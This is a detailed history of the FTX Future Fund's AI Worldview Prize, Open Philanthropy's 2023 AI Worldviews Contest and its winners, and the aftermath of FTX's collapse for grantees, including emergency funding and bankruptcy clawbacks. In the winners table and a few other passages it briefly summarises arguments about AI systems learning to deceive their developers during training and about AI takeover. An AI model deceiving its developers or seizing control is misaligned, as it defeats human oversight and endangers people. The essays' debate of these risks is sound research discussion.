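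On this reasoning, an essay that changed Beckstead's estimate could matter more than most technical research, because it would change the value of every AI grant the fund was considering. The prizes were also far larger than the average AI grant of about $260,000. A researcher who wanted a large impact or the money had a good reason to pause alignment work for three months and write about probabilities.

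A forum member called Emrik (2022) objected to this in *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* He argued that someone could predict everything about AGI perfectly without making it any safer, and that people who try to solve the problem learn a lot about its difficulty anyway. He also noted that a cheap, working solution to alignment would itself lower the estimate of catastrophe, so the contest didn't have to be about forecasting. A commenter replied that the information was worth a lot to this funder, which might move almost all its money into AI if the risk turned out to be high enough. Emrik soon gave his arguments less weight, but he still thought forecasting was wasteful for anyone whose estimate already favoured direct work and was unlikely to change.

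A more serious problem was that the fund offered prizes for only some of the information it needed. Michael Dickens, a reader of the announcement, compared two arguments that would each make AI grants look ten times less worthwhile: that the chance of catastrophe was 1.5% instead of 15%, or that solving alignment would cost ten times as much as the fund expected. Dickens thought the second would be much easier to show, but the fund offered no prize for it.

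The rules also excluded other important arguments. The fund had named concentration of power as one of its two main worries about AI, yet all three propositions concerned either loss of control or the date of AGI. A forum member called weeatquince listed further examples, including the arguments that some other risk was more pressing and that nobody should base decisions on forecasts of distant technology. The fund had also said in its announcement that it might be focusing on the wrong aspects of AI, but an entrant who proved this could not win one of the large prizes for it. Beckstead confirmed the gap and said the staff had wanted to start with something they could explain and judge cleanly, and might run broader contests later.

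### Persuading one man

Guy Raveh, another forum member, found it "kinda weird and unproductive" to offer so much money for changing one person's views when an entrant could try to persuade many people. The fund had already explained in its announcement that it was using its own probabilities because they determined its grants, and that it would learn most from arguments that changed them. It said it wasn't presenting them as authoritative.

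That was a reasonable aim for a funder, but it made the contest hard to enter. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, began writing a case for higher risk but got stuck. He and Beckstead had probably read most of the same arguments, and he didn't know which of Beckstead's beliefs explained their disagreement. Beckstead pointed him to Carlsmith's premises and suggested explaining which probabilities should change. This was useful for critics who accepted Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem, but anyone who rejected it had to build a replacement first.

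The commenter nostalgebraist doubted that outside experts could persuade the fund. Open Philanthropy had already paid experts to review two of the reports the fund relied on, and nostalgebraist read several of the reviews as strong objections. One reviewer, the economist Dietrich Vollrath, put the chance of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". The fund still cited the reports, and nostalgebraist wanted to know why the reviews had made so little difference.

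Davidson, who wrote both reports, answered that he had published a response to every review and that nostalgebraist had made the reviews sound harsher than they were. He was right that two of the three reviews of his report on AGI dates mostly criticised its precision and didn't argue that the estimate was too high or too low, but Vollrath plainly disagreed with the conclusion of the other report. Davidson's replies explained why the reviews hadn't changed his own mind, but entrants still had to guess at Beckstead's reasoning.

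### Large shifts and one-sided arguments

The fund paid for changes in its beliefs, though it would not know for decades whether those changes had made its beliefs more accurate. Beckstead preferred large shifts because they were easier to recognise and had clearer consequences for grants. He accepted that this rewarded people for disagreeing with him. Those who agreed could still compete for the $200,000 prize for a standard reference.

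One commenter gave a mathematical reason to favour large shifts in probability. Suppose a funder thinks two futures are equally likely and divides its money evenly between preparing for each. If it learns that one has a 51% chance, it should move 1% of its money to that one, and each dollar moved does only slightly more good. If the chance is 60%, it should move ten times as much money, and each dollar moved gains about ten times as much. The larger shift is therefore worth about a hundred times as much.

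But a funder can pay more for larger shifts without using thresholds. Another commenter proposed paying for each unit of change, in either direction. Under the fund's rules, an entrant who found good evidence on both sides would do better to publish the evidence for only one, since the two sides might cancel out and win nothing. Two essays that each moved Beckstead halfway to a threshold would also be a problem, although the fund reserved the right to split a prize between them.

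Another reader showed how someone might exploit the wording. A nuclear war before 2070 could ruin humanity's future for reasons that had little to do with AI, but if AGI had already spread through military intelligence, it would be part of the chain of events that led to the war. The reader promised to include arguments like this unless the fund clarified its question, because they would raise the probability without helping the fund understand AI. The open call had already shown that people would fit their projects to a funder's categories, and the prize gave them a reason to do the same with the definition of a catastrophe.

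### The superforecasters and the entries nobody had to read

The fund had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI, and it acknowledged that entrants might not trust it to judge fairly whether that had been a mistake. As a check, it asked Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, to choose a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. The fund described them as a "lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people" but admitted that they had shown their forecasting skill only over short periods.

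The panel would decide independently whether the fund had wrongly passed over an entry. If the panel thought someone deserved one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay at least $200,000 to one such person for each proposition. This was a partial check on the fund's judgment, because an argument that would have won $1.5 million from Beckstead might earn only $200,000 if he rejected it and the superforecasters accepted it. The philosopher David Thorstad wanted someone less worried about AI on the main judging panel as well.

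The superforecasters would also see only entries that had attracted a lot of votes or nominations. The fund did not plan to read every entry, and it expected a winning essay to get a lot of positive attention or reach it through people it trusted. One commenter warned that good work by unknown authors could be overlooked. Open Philanthropy had read every entry in a recent contest, and about half of the winners had received almost no attention on the forum. Raveh added that the experts who voted on these forums mostly shared the fund's views or were more pessimistic.

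Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, thought the announcement's phrasing and choice of sources would put off people from outside the community. Linch thought three months was too short for anyone who didn't already have an argument or draft. The fund did let entrants use a form to submit essays published elsewhere, which it then copied to the EA Forum.

### What people entered

LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) lists 43 posts tagged for the contest, including a few late additions. Votes gave five of them more than 100 points and 17 a negative score. Many of the unpopular posts argued that AGI was far off or impossible. The fund relied partly on such votes, so it would probably have ignored most of these posts. Readers had no easy way to tell whether the arguments were bad or just unwelcome.

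However, the forum post with the most points was sceptical. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) set out the usual argument for AI catastrophe step by step, beginning with the claim that superhuman AI systems would probably pursue goals of their own, and then listed its many weaknesses. Katja Grace led AI Impacts, the group that regrantors had paid to survey AI researchers. Her own site dates the list to 31 August, three weeks before the announcement, so it might not have been eligible.

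The anonymous writer porby took the other side in *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* (2022, revised 2023), arguing that researchers had already reproduced a surprising amount of intelligence with very little effort, and that a little more effort would take them much further. The writer's median date for AGI was about 2030. Accepting that estimate would mean putting the chance of AGI by 2043 well above 50%, past the threshold for a $500,000 prize. The writer produced the essay because of the prize.

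### Trevor Klee and the history of nuclear power

A week after the announcement, Trevor Klee asked the fund to slow its spending. He thought the prize was far too large but entered anyway, hoping to put the money towards his pharmaceutical business or his rent. His entry, *AGI timelines ignore the social factor at their peril*, argued that Beckstead had considered only technical obstacles and should cut his probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 2%.

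Klee's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. Nobody died, but huge protests followed. Regulators authorised no new reactors in the United States until 2012, although electricity sales roughly doubled. He expected that a moderately capable AI system would likewise cause a frightening accident long before AGI arrived, and that governments would respond with rules that delayed AGI for decades. In one of his scenarios, an automated security system keeps a school locked during a shooting. In another, a drug cartel uses AI to invent new forms of methamphetamine. He also thought that armed forces might take control of the technology, and that China's government would restrict AI if it saw a threat to its power.

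An FTX Foundation employee who didn't work for the Future Fund asked under Klee's post how likely all this had to be. To reduce 20% to below 2%, Klee had to remove more than 90% of the original chance. A serious incident would be enough if it was 95% likely to happen before AGI and 95% likely to delay AGI beyond 2043. Together, these give about a 90% chance of delay, which leaves just under 2%. If Beckstead had already allowed for some public backlash, the probabilities would have to be even higher.

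Klee agreed that this described his argument and said he would welcome a discussion of the 95% figure. His essay doesn't support a number that high. He wrote that none of his four scenarios would be "death knells for AI development", and that each would only make it slower and more expensive. The nuclear example shows that a public reaction can stop an industry for decades, but one case isn't enough to establish that this happens 95% of the time.

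Klee could have won the $500,000 prize with a smaller claim. He only had to halve Beckstead's estimate, which would have taken about a 71% chance for each step. Some sceptics gave lower odds than that. In 2023 Ted Sanders co-wrote an essay that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, but gave only a 30% chance that regulation would derail it. On that estimate, Klee's point would have lowered Beckstead's 20% to 14%, which was not enough to win either threshold prize.

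Klee's deeper objection was that he didn't understand how anyone could put an exact probability on AGI by 2043. He had studied geosciences, where researchers wrote whole papers about how to estimate the chance of a given amount of warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change explained its models and assumptions before it gave a probability, and he thought the fund should do the same.

Beckstead replied that he was offering something like "thoughtfully explaining your bets", not science. He compared his estimate to valuing Helion Energy, a fusion company with no revenue. Nobody can calculate its value rigorously, but an investor still has to decide what price to pay. Klee answered that investors are short of time and information, whereas the fund had $1.5 million and, even on the most aggressive forecasts, years to spare. He suggested hiring 20 postdoctoral researchers for six months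 to collect everyone's assumptions and build a model that others could check.

Beckstead didn't believe that such a group could bring the subject close to the IPCC's standard, and said the fund would have organised one if he did. He was probably right about the standard, but Klee had also proposed a more modest goal, a model that let readers change an assumption and see how the answer changed. That would have helped entrants find out where they disagreed with Beckstead, which Habryka had been unable to do. Twenty people working for six months is ten person-years, so the top prize would have covered $150,000 per person-year.

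The two men also disagreed about whether the prize was needed. Klee said he would have written his essay for free, or at least for a much smaller prize. Beckstead replied that it would be evidence against the prize if the fund learned no more in the next three months than in any other three.

### An unpaid prize and a smaller contest

The fund never finished the test, because its team resigned and FTX went bankrupt in November, about six weeks before the deadline. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, told entrants that they were very unlikely to receive any prizes and that he was very sad about the disruption. Some had already spent weeks on their essays.

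On 21 November, ten days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy (2022) announced that it would run its own contest the following year. It did not want people's work to go to waste, so it accepted anything first published on or after 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund had announced its prize. It specified that this was a new contest and not a continuation of the old one.

Open Philanthropy (2023) gave the details in March and set a deadline of 31 May. Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of catastrophe given AGI by 2070. The six prizes totaled $225,000, with a maximum of $50,000 each. The total was a little more than the minimum the Future Fund had promised, but the top prize was a thirtieth of the Future Fund's.

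The new rules addressed several complaints about the old ones. A panel of Open Philanthropy employees replaced a single person, and the funder kept their names secret so that entrants couldn't write for one reader's beliefs. Judges would read every entry made in good faith. An essay could win by clarifying a concept or identifying what people really disagreed about, even if it didn't push anyone past a threshold or change a central estimate. Changes in a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the decision and clarity about the underlying concepts for 33%.

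The panelists disagreed with one another by more than any essay was likely to move them, although they were colleagues at a funder with an outlook similar to the Future Fund's and had read much of the same research. Their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the two thresholds at which the Future Fund had said its thinking would change significantly. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe given AGI ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Those two estimates differ by a factor of 19 in odds, which is more than the 17-fold shift for which the Future Fund had offered $1.5 million.

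Open Philanthropy still judged the entries itself. Thorstad objected again, arguing that a like-minded group tends to reinforce its own opinions and that outside experts usually judge scientific prizes. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, shared the worry about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people with the same basic outlook as the staff, and feared that the judges might miss a good point made in an unfamiliar style. But he thought an outsider would find it harder to tell what would change Open Philanthropy's thinking. That is a good reason for insiders to judge which entries persuaded them, but it doesn't address Thorstad's point that a good argument and a persuasive one may differ.

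### The winners and what they changed

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners that September.

| Prize | Entry | Main argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50,000 | *AGI and the EMH*, by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | People who expected AI to bring great wealth or extinction soon would save less, which would raise interest rates. Rates were too low for investors to expect either within 30 years. |
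| $50,000 | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, by Quintin Pope | Human abilities grew suddenly because people began passing on what they learned. This gives little reason to expect AI abilities to leap ahead of safety methods. |
| $37,500 | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, by David Wheaton | AI in training would probably learn the goal its developers intended before it became able to plan to deceive them. |
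| $37,500 | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable events in the past give a starting estimate for the risk of an AI takeover. |
| $25,000 | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Michael Cohen | AI trained only to imitate people is unlikely to try to wipe them out. |
| $25,000 | *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Alex Bates | Uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe makes a low-risk future more likely than an average estimate suggests. |

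Bates's essay, published on 18 October 2022, was originally an entry for the Future Fund's prize and was one of the most popular in the EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) collection. Bates gathered people's estimates for each step on the way to an AI catastrophe and combined them using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives much less weight to high estimates than an ordinary average. For example, if one person puts a risk at 1% and another at 50%, the ordinary average is about 26% and Bates's method gives 9%.

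Critics disagreed about how much this choice mattered. Zach Stein-Perlman thought Bates should have reported the ordinary average, which was 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean, which has a good record in forecasting, and objected instead that Bates had treated each person's answers to different steps as independent. Someone pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the next. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Their own probabilities for both steps together are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 25%.

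Zvi Mowshowitz, who had published a rebuttal to the interest-rate essay months earlier, was confused that the judges rated it so highly. Daniel Eth, another commenter, thought it was already obvious that markets weren't expecting AGI, since investors rarely mentioned it. Ted Sanders, whose own essay hadn't won, replied that investors lose money when they are wrong, so their view is at least some evidence. But it is weak evidence if few of them have considered the question.

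Open Philanthropy gave the largest single award, $75,000, to the Forecasting Research Institute for work outside the contest, a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists tried to persuade one another about threats to humanity. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI.

All six winning essays gave reasons to worry less, and some readers took this to mean that Open Philanthropy had become less worried. Schukraft replied that the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own outlook, so the winners were naturally more sceptical than the judges. He said he wouldn't interpret the entries "as collectively moving our views a ton". Another commenter, Shay Ben Moshe, asked whether any entry had changed a judge's estimate, and how. The announcement gives no example, and it says the judges rejected some of the winners'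 arguments and conclusions.

Neither funder publicly reported a new probability because of its contest. The Future Fund closed before it could, and Open Philanthropy paid $300,000, including the separate award, for work that it found useful but that didn't greatly change its views. Mowshowitz feared that most of the effort would be wasted because readers couldn't tell which points had impressed the judges and which had only clarified a disagreement. A list of each judge's estimates before and after reading the winning entries would have told readers much of this.

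### The 2022 probabilities in 2026

By December 2026, a little over four of the twenty years to 2043 had passed without a transformation on the scale of the fund's definition. Beckstead's curve gave AGI only about a 4% chance of arriving by then, so its absence is little evidence of whether he was right. The passing of those years without AGI should, on its own, have lowered his estimate for 2043 from 20% to about 16%. But AI has improved very quickly since 2022, which is a strong reason to raise the estimate, because he had named fast progress in deep learning as his reason for not ruling out an early date.

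Nobody can check the 15% estimate until AGI exists, and even then the outcome will depend on what people do beforehand. Dickens had pointed out that the Future Fund was estimating a risk that its own grants were supposed to reduce. If the grants were reducing that risk, the fund's collapse raised it slightly.

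## The collapse of November 2022 and the grantees left without money

FTX fell from apparent health to bankruptcy in nine days. On 2 November 2022, the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research held much of its wealth in FTT, a token FTX had issued. If FTT lost its value, Alameda might fail and cause FTX to fail too. Customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars, and on 8 November FTX stopped paying them. The Scientist's *FTX Collapse Imperils Philanthropic Research Funding* cites a Wall Street Journal report that FTX had lent Alameda more than half of its customers' $16 billion.

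The Future Fund's team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned on 10 November. In an open letter quoted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), they wrote that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and they condemned any deception by FTX's leaders. They gave grantees an email address and promised to answer questions as best they could in their personal capacities. They could offer little more because they no longer had any say over the money.

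FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In November 2023, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of two counts of wire fraud and five of conspiracy, for stealing customers' money and deceiving FTX's investors and Alameda's lenders. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

### How much money never arrived

The best available figure for the unpaid grants comes from one anonymous person familiar with the fund, who told Bloomberg News that it would never pay about $90 million of what it had promised. That total, reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*, covers all causes. The fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Kahn (2022) in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. These figures suggest that roughly half the money never reached the grantees, or a little less if the fund made many new promises in its last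 ten weeks.

Neither figure lists AI safety separately, but the fund's earlier totals allow a rough estimate. AI received about 15% of the money committed by mid-June, and perhaps 20% by the end of the summer. If AI grantees bore the same share of the losses, they missed out on between $14 million and $18 million. The real figure may well be lower, because many AI grants were small and short. A student funded for a summer project had probably finished it by November, but a professor with a three-year grant might still have been waiting for most of the money.

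The newsletter article *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* repeats a much larger figure from the New York Times, $530 million that FTX had given or promised to more than 70 AI-related organisations. That total includes a $500 million investment in the AI company Anthropic, which had already received the money. The remaining $30 million matches the amount the article says the Future Fund had set aside for AI safety.

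### What grantees faced

Bloomberg News tried to contact each of the roughly 200 grantees listed on the fund's website, but many declined an interview or didn't reply. The people at AI groups who talked to the New York Times spoke anonymously. So the most detailed accounts come largely from neighbouring fields, although AI safety grantees faced the same practical problems.

Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at the University of Cambridge in October 2022, expecting a promised grant of $158,000 to cover his fees and living costs. Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that the money had not arrived by November, but that Kettnaker expected it in time for his first end-of-term bill. His college gave him until 31 January to find another funder. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on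 hold and left on 1 February.

Someone who had left a job to retrain in alignment research would have been in a similar position, probably without a job to return to. The fund had made many grants of this kind, each covering a few months of salary or study.

Other grantees had received only part of their money. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had received the first instalment of a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation for reporting on pandemics and bioterrorism. It expected two more, in April 2023 and April 2024. ProPublica's leaders told staff they would continue the work with other resources, which a new AI safety group might not have had. If such a group had hired four researchers on a two-year grant and received only the first year's money, it would have had a few months to replace the rest or start dismissing people.

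Grantees who had been paid in full might also lose the money, because FTX's creditors could demand it back. 1Day Sooner, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, had received its $350,000 in August and had not spent it. A spokesperson told Bloomberg News that it had no immediate plans to spend it. People at AI groups told the New York Times that they also feared having to return their grants. One student in the United States, with a grant of more than $150,000, was trying to return the money before anyone asked for it.

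The same student believed, judging by the size of online groups and forums, that hundreds of university students had each received between $10,000 and $50,000. Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000. Students who had already spent their grants on rent could find even small amounts impossible to repay.

Applicants still under review lost only a chance of funding, but some may have turned down other work while they waited. Others, such as the projects chosen by Clearer Thinking, were waiting for money from an organisation that the fund had promised to support.

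A few organisations had avoided the problem by turning the fund down. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, declined $7.5 million after checking the donor. MITRE, a research organisation, declined $485,000 for work on bioweapon security. Neither explained its decision. Ridge Barker, a lawyer, argued that non-profits and academics couldn't reasonably have been expected to spot the fraud, since large investors with far greater resources had examined FTX and missed it.

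### Emergency grants

Three funders offered help that November.

| Funder | Who could apply | Money available | How it chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | Affected people and groups working on AI risk, biosecurity or the longtermist community | No fixed total | Its usual test of cost-effectiveness, with some allowance for continuity |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Charities, and projects hosted by charities | About $10 million | About 20 volunteers each decided how to use their own budget |
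| Nonlinear | Any Future Fund grantee | Under $10,000 each | Whether a small bridging grant would help substantially |

Nonlinear, a small effective altruist organisation, was the first to respond. Woods, Spartz and Spartz (2022) invited applications in *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* two days after the bankruptcy, using a form that took less than ten minutes to complete. The money came from their own savings and from private donors, and the grants were meant only to keep people going for a short time. $10,000 would last just over three weeks at the rate of Thomas Kwa's three-month research grant. Nonlinear later closed the form and sent people to the other two funders.

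The Survival and Flourishing Fund could already make grants between its twice-yearly rounds through volunteers called speculation grantors. Its organisers said these volunteers had a combined budget of about $10 million, up from $4 million at first. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor, doubled the budgets in response to what the fund called "the recent extraordinary need". A commenter under *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets* understood this as bringing money forward from the next round, not increasing the total. It could save a group that was about to miss its payroll, but it left less for everyone who applied later. Individual researchers couldn't apply unless a charity agreed to host their work.

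The volunteers' budgets rose or fell depending on how the fund's main panel later valued their grants. The Future Fund had rewarded regrantors in much the same way, and both systems had a similar weakness. One commenter imagined a project with a 10% chance of looking better than everything else in the round and a serious chance of doing great harm. If harm could never push a project's score below zero, a volunteer who wanted a bigger budget would have a reason to back such a project.

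Another commenter thought that people who had avoided FTX's money because they rightly distrusted the company should also get some reward, since the rescue would otherwise help only those who had relied on FTX.

### Open Philanthropy's call for affected grantees

In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had not received all their money, those who wanted to set it aside to return to FTX's customers or creditors, and anyone else whose funding had been disrupted. It prioritized urgent cases that were very likely to succeed, aimed to answer most others within six weeks, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applications.

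One applicant assumed they would have to update their old proposal, including the project's "pathway to impact". Another, Vael, replied that the form's instructions were to attach what people had sent to the Future Fund and not to write anything new. This spared people a lot of work at a bad time. It also meant that Open Philanthropy began with impact stories written for a different funder when money seemed plentiful, and judged them by a stricter standard.

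A reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could guarantee to cover any repayments that FTX's creditors demanded from grantees, but staff didn't plan to. Another commenter pointed out that such a guarantee could make lawsuits more likely, since suing a grantee with no savings is rarely worthwhile unless a wealthy funder has agreed to pay.

Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 for individuals' career plans and listed its grants to affected organisations separately, so this figure is only part of the rescue funding. It also doesn't show how many people applied or how many rejected applicants left the field.

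Private donors also wanted to help. The blogger Scott Alexander collected names and emailed donors, asking those who could give more than $250,000 to write to Open Philanthropy and the rest to write to Nonlinear. The forum member JanB reposted the email with Alexander's permission. In it, Alexander also said that he didn't know Nonlinear well and that some forum members had raised concerns about it. An anonymous commenter had reported second-hand complaints about how Nonlinear's leaders treated staff, and Kat Woods, one of its founders, disputed them.

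Alexander expected the rescuers to support some projects that would normally seem marginal, because they also wanted to show that people could safely take a job in effective altruism. He thought this was honourable, but advised donors who didn't care about the movement's reputation to choose projects themselves. Open Philanthropy had promised only to count the benefits of continuity, and otherwise to use the same standard as for any other longtermist grant.

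Open Philanthropy let large donors either contribute to its effort or ask to see particular kinds of applications. Stern, who worked there, acknowledged that the first option meant "effectively funging us". If a donor paid for a grant that Open Philanthropy would have made anyway, the grantee gained nothing extra, and Open Philanthropy had more to spend elsewhere. A donor who wanted to save a project that Open Philanthropy would have rejected had to choose the second option.

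### The pause and the higher bar

Open Philanthropy was making these decisions while most of its own longtermist grantmaking was on hold, a pause Karnofsky had announced in November. It had no money in FTX and still expected to spend billions of dollars on longtermist causes over the coming decades. But it now had to consider many projects that FTX would otherwise have funded, and its own donors had lost money as technology shares fell. It stopped most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and growing effective altruism while it worked out how much to raise its "bar" for funding. It kept its existing commitments and continued to make some small, urgent grants.

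Forum readers disagreed about whether the bar should rise much. One argued that each new dollar should do an unusual amount of good, because the researchers, their ideas and the vetting already done all remained and only the money was gone. This reader suggested asking the former Future Fund team which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about. According to Alexander, Open Philanthropy was taking advice from that team.

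Another reader replied that FTX's support didn't necessarily mean a project was good, and preferred to give weaker projects three months of funding to wind down. The Future Fund screened regrants lightly, which supports some of this caution.

The pause ended around the turn of the year. In Karnofsky (2023), *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, he explained how Open Philanthropy had set the new bar:

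1. The head of each team ranked its grants from the previous 18 months. The rule was roughly that if Open Philanthropy could make only one of two grants, the one it would choose ranked higher. Karnofsky merged the lists and added some grants by FTX-linked funders.
2. Staff worked out how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. With investment returns of 5% after inflation, a funder can spend about 8% of its starting capital each year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50 years. For every $1 billion, that is $80 million or $55 million a year.
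3. They divided the ranked grants into tiers and added up what each possible cut-off would cost. They decided to fund anything as good as the top four tiers, and to fund the fifth only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had given to longtermist projects in those 18 months would have cleared the new bar outright. Another 30% would have qualified under the conditions, and the remaining 30% would not have qualified. Karnofsky stressed that the grants below the bar hadn't been bad, but there were more good projects competing for the money.

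He also described a method he thought would be better in theory. A funder would estimate how much each grant reduced the chance of an existential catastrophe per dollar, then fund everything above a set value. He had tried this and seen others try it, but he had never found the results convincing enough to depart from his more informal judgements. Since the largest funder in AI safety didn't trust such estimates enough to decide what to fund, an applicant's own estimate of their project's effect on extinction risk was unlikely to count for much.

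Applicants couldn't see the new standard either, because it depended on comparisons with particular grants. The commenter weeatquince, who helped start new charities, asked Open Philanthropy to publish the tiers. From the published grants alone, weeatquince couldn't tell how much a grant depended on trust in the people running a project and how much on the project's expected effect. This uncertainty made founders more hesitant to begin. Another commenter, Aleks_K, objected that readers would treat the tiers as a ranking of organisations, although the staff had judged particular grants. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities and Oliver Habryka of Lightcone were willing to let Open Philanthropy publish their own tiers.

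Open Philanthropy gave more in 2022 despite the higher bar. Berger reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that its grants across all causes rose from about $400 million in 2021 to more than $650 million in 2022, even though its assets lost almost half their value that year. Karnofsky expected longtermist giving to stay level or grow. Technical AI safety funding later grew quickly, though too late for anyone who had needed a salary in December 2022. Open Philanthropy (2025) put its grants in that area at $40 million in 2024 and on course for over $130 million in 2025.

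### How the fund's design made the harm worse

The Future Fund's main donors all depended on the same group of companies. When those companies collapsed, Bankman-Fried lost nearly 94% of his wealth within days, and the other donors couldn't make up the difference because their fortunes fell too. The obvious alternative for most AI grantees was Open Philanthropy, but it had also lost money that year and so was becoming harder to persuade.

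The team's letter also implies that the fund didn't hold enough money of its own to keep its promises. Howcroft notes that the fund never disclosed an endowment. A foundation that promises a student four years of support can set aside the full amount when it makes the promise, so the student no longer depends on the donor's fortunes. Karnofsky pointed out that some of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth was already inside foundations. A reserve would have protected the Future Fund's grantees from an ordinary business failure, the danger 80,000 Hours had warned about in 2021, though FTX's creditors might have pursued that money too.

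Quick payment helped anyone whose grant ended before November, but a quick promise caused problems when it led someone to resign or enrol before the money arrived. Kettnaker was a month into his course when FTX collapsed. The fund could have reduced this risk by advising people not to give anything up until they had been paid, or by paying the first year in advance.

The fund's interest in scale, which had led some applicants to ask for very large budgets, meant that organisations had more to lose if the money stopped. If a new alignment group employed ten people at $150,000 each and lost its only funder, it would have to find $1.5 million a year. A group with two employees at the same salary would have to find $300,000. The smaller group might survive on a few private donations, while the larger one would probably need another major funder.

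Established charities could plan for the loss of a major funder. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the Future Fund's largest grantees, had listed the "loss of major donors" as a significant risk in its filings with the British charity regulator. A first-time grantee with one funder might recognise the same risk but have no way to reduce it.

Still, many of the projects would probably not have existed without the fund, whose regrantors had found people its own staff didn't know about. If the $90 million and $160 million figures are about right, around $70 million reached grantees. AI Impacts had published its survey of machine learning researchers by August, and the students in ML Safety Scholars had finished their course before the collapse.

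This is a good defence of making the grants, but a weaker one of how the fund promised them. The fund could have supported the same researchers while paying in advance or setting money aside, though it might then have had to promise less. The argument is also strongest for people who gave up little to accept a grant. Kettnaker would probably have been better off with an early rejection, because he would have had time to look for another scholarship before his course began.

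## The bankruptcy estate's claims on money already granted, 2022 to 2026

Grantees who had already received their money could still have to return it. After FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, new managers took over its companies and began collecting money to repay customers and other creditors. Lawyers call the companies' assets and the people managing them the bankruptcy estate. An estate can demand back some of the payments a company made before it failed, a recovery known as a clawback.

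### How a bankrupt company can recover a grant

Within days of the bankruptcy filing, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts on the EA Forum as Molly, explained the two main kinds of clawback in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022).

The more common kind is a preference claim, which keeps a failing company from favouring some creditors over others. Suppose a company owes two suppliers $100,000 each and has only $100,000 left. If it pays one in full a week before filing for bankruptcy, the other gets nothing. A preference claim can recover the $100,000 so that both can share it. As the law firm Cooley's *Bankruptcy Preferences FAQ* explains, neither the company nor the supplier has to have done anything wrong.

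Preference claims cover payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing. Courts count backwards from the filing date, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Avoidance Powers*, so for FTX the period began on 13 August 2022. The payment must also have settled an existing debt. A grant paid under an agreement signed weeks earlier might meet this requirement, but an unexpected gift would not. The recipient could then argue that the payment was ordinary. Most courts accept this defence even for a first payment, if it followed the terms of the agreement.

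Molly thought the estate would probably ask for money back from anyone a bankrupt FTX company had paid since about mid-August. One commenter understood from lawyers that preference claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Another pointed out that both could be true, because the estate could send a demand letter at very little cost even if its claim was weak.

The second kind, a fraudulent-transfer claim, was a bigger threat to grantees. Under federal law, an estate can use it to recover transfers made up to two years before the bankruptcy, and state law, which the estate can also use, often allows four. All Future Fund grants fell within the two-year period, since the fund opened less than nine months before the bankruptcy.

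The estate can recover a payment as a fraudulent transfer even if the recipient didn't know about any fraud. It can win by proving that the company made the payment in order to cheat its creditors. It can also win without proving dishonest intent, if the company was insolvent when it paid and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. Almost any gift meets the condition about value. In a case described by Church Law & Tax, a church fighting to keep a $20,000 donation didn't dispute that the donor had received less than equivalent value.

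Someone who took the money in good faith has a defence only to the extent that they gave FTX value for it. A shop that sold FTX $50,000 worth of computers at a normal price could keep the money because FTX's creditors could sell the computers, whereas a grantee who spent $50,000 on alignment research gave the creditors nothing they could sell.

A commenter on Molly's post made this point about charitable work in general. Another suggested, cynically, that FTX had received something of value because its grants improved its reputation. If a grantee used that argument, a court would have to decide what the reputation was worth, and the grantee would be claiming that the grant had helped FTX look trustworthy while it was taking customers' money.

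### Why the protection for charitable gifts did not cover FTX's money

Congress has protected some charitable gifts from clawbacks since 1998. Before that, some courts had let trustees, who collect a bankrupt debtor's assets, recover donations as fraudulent transfers (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Report 105-556*, 1998). Members of Congress were particularly worried about people who gave part of their income to a church and later went bankrupt. The new law protected gifts of up to 15% of the donor's gross income for the year, and larger ones if they were consistent with the donor's past giving.

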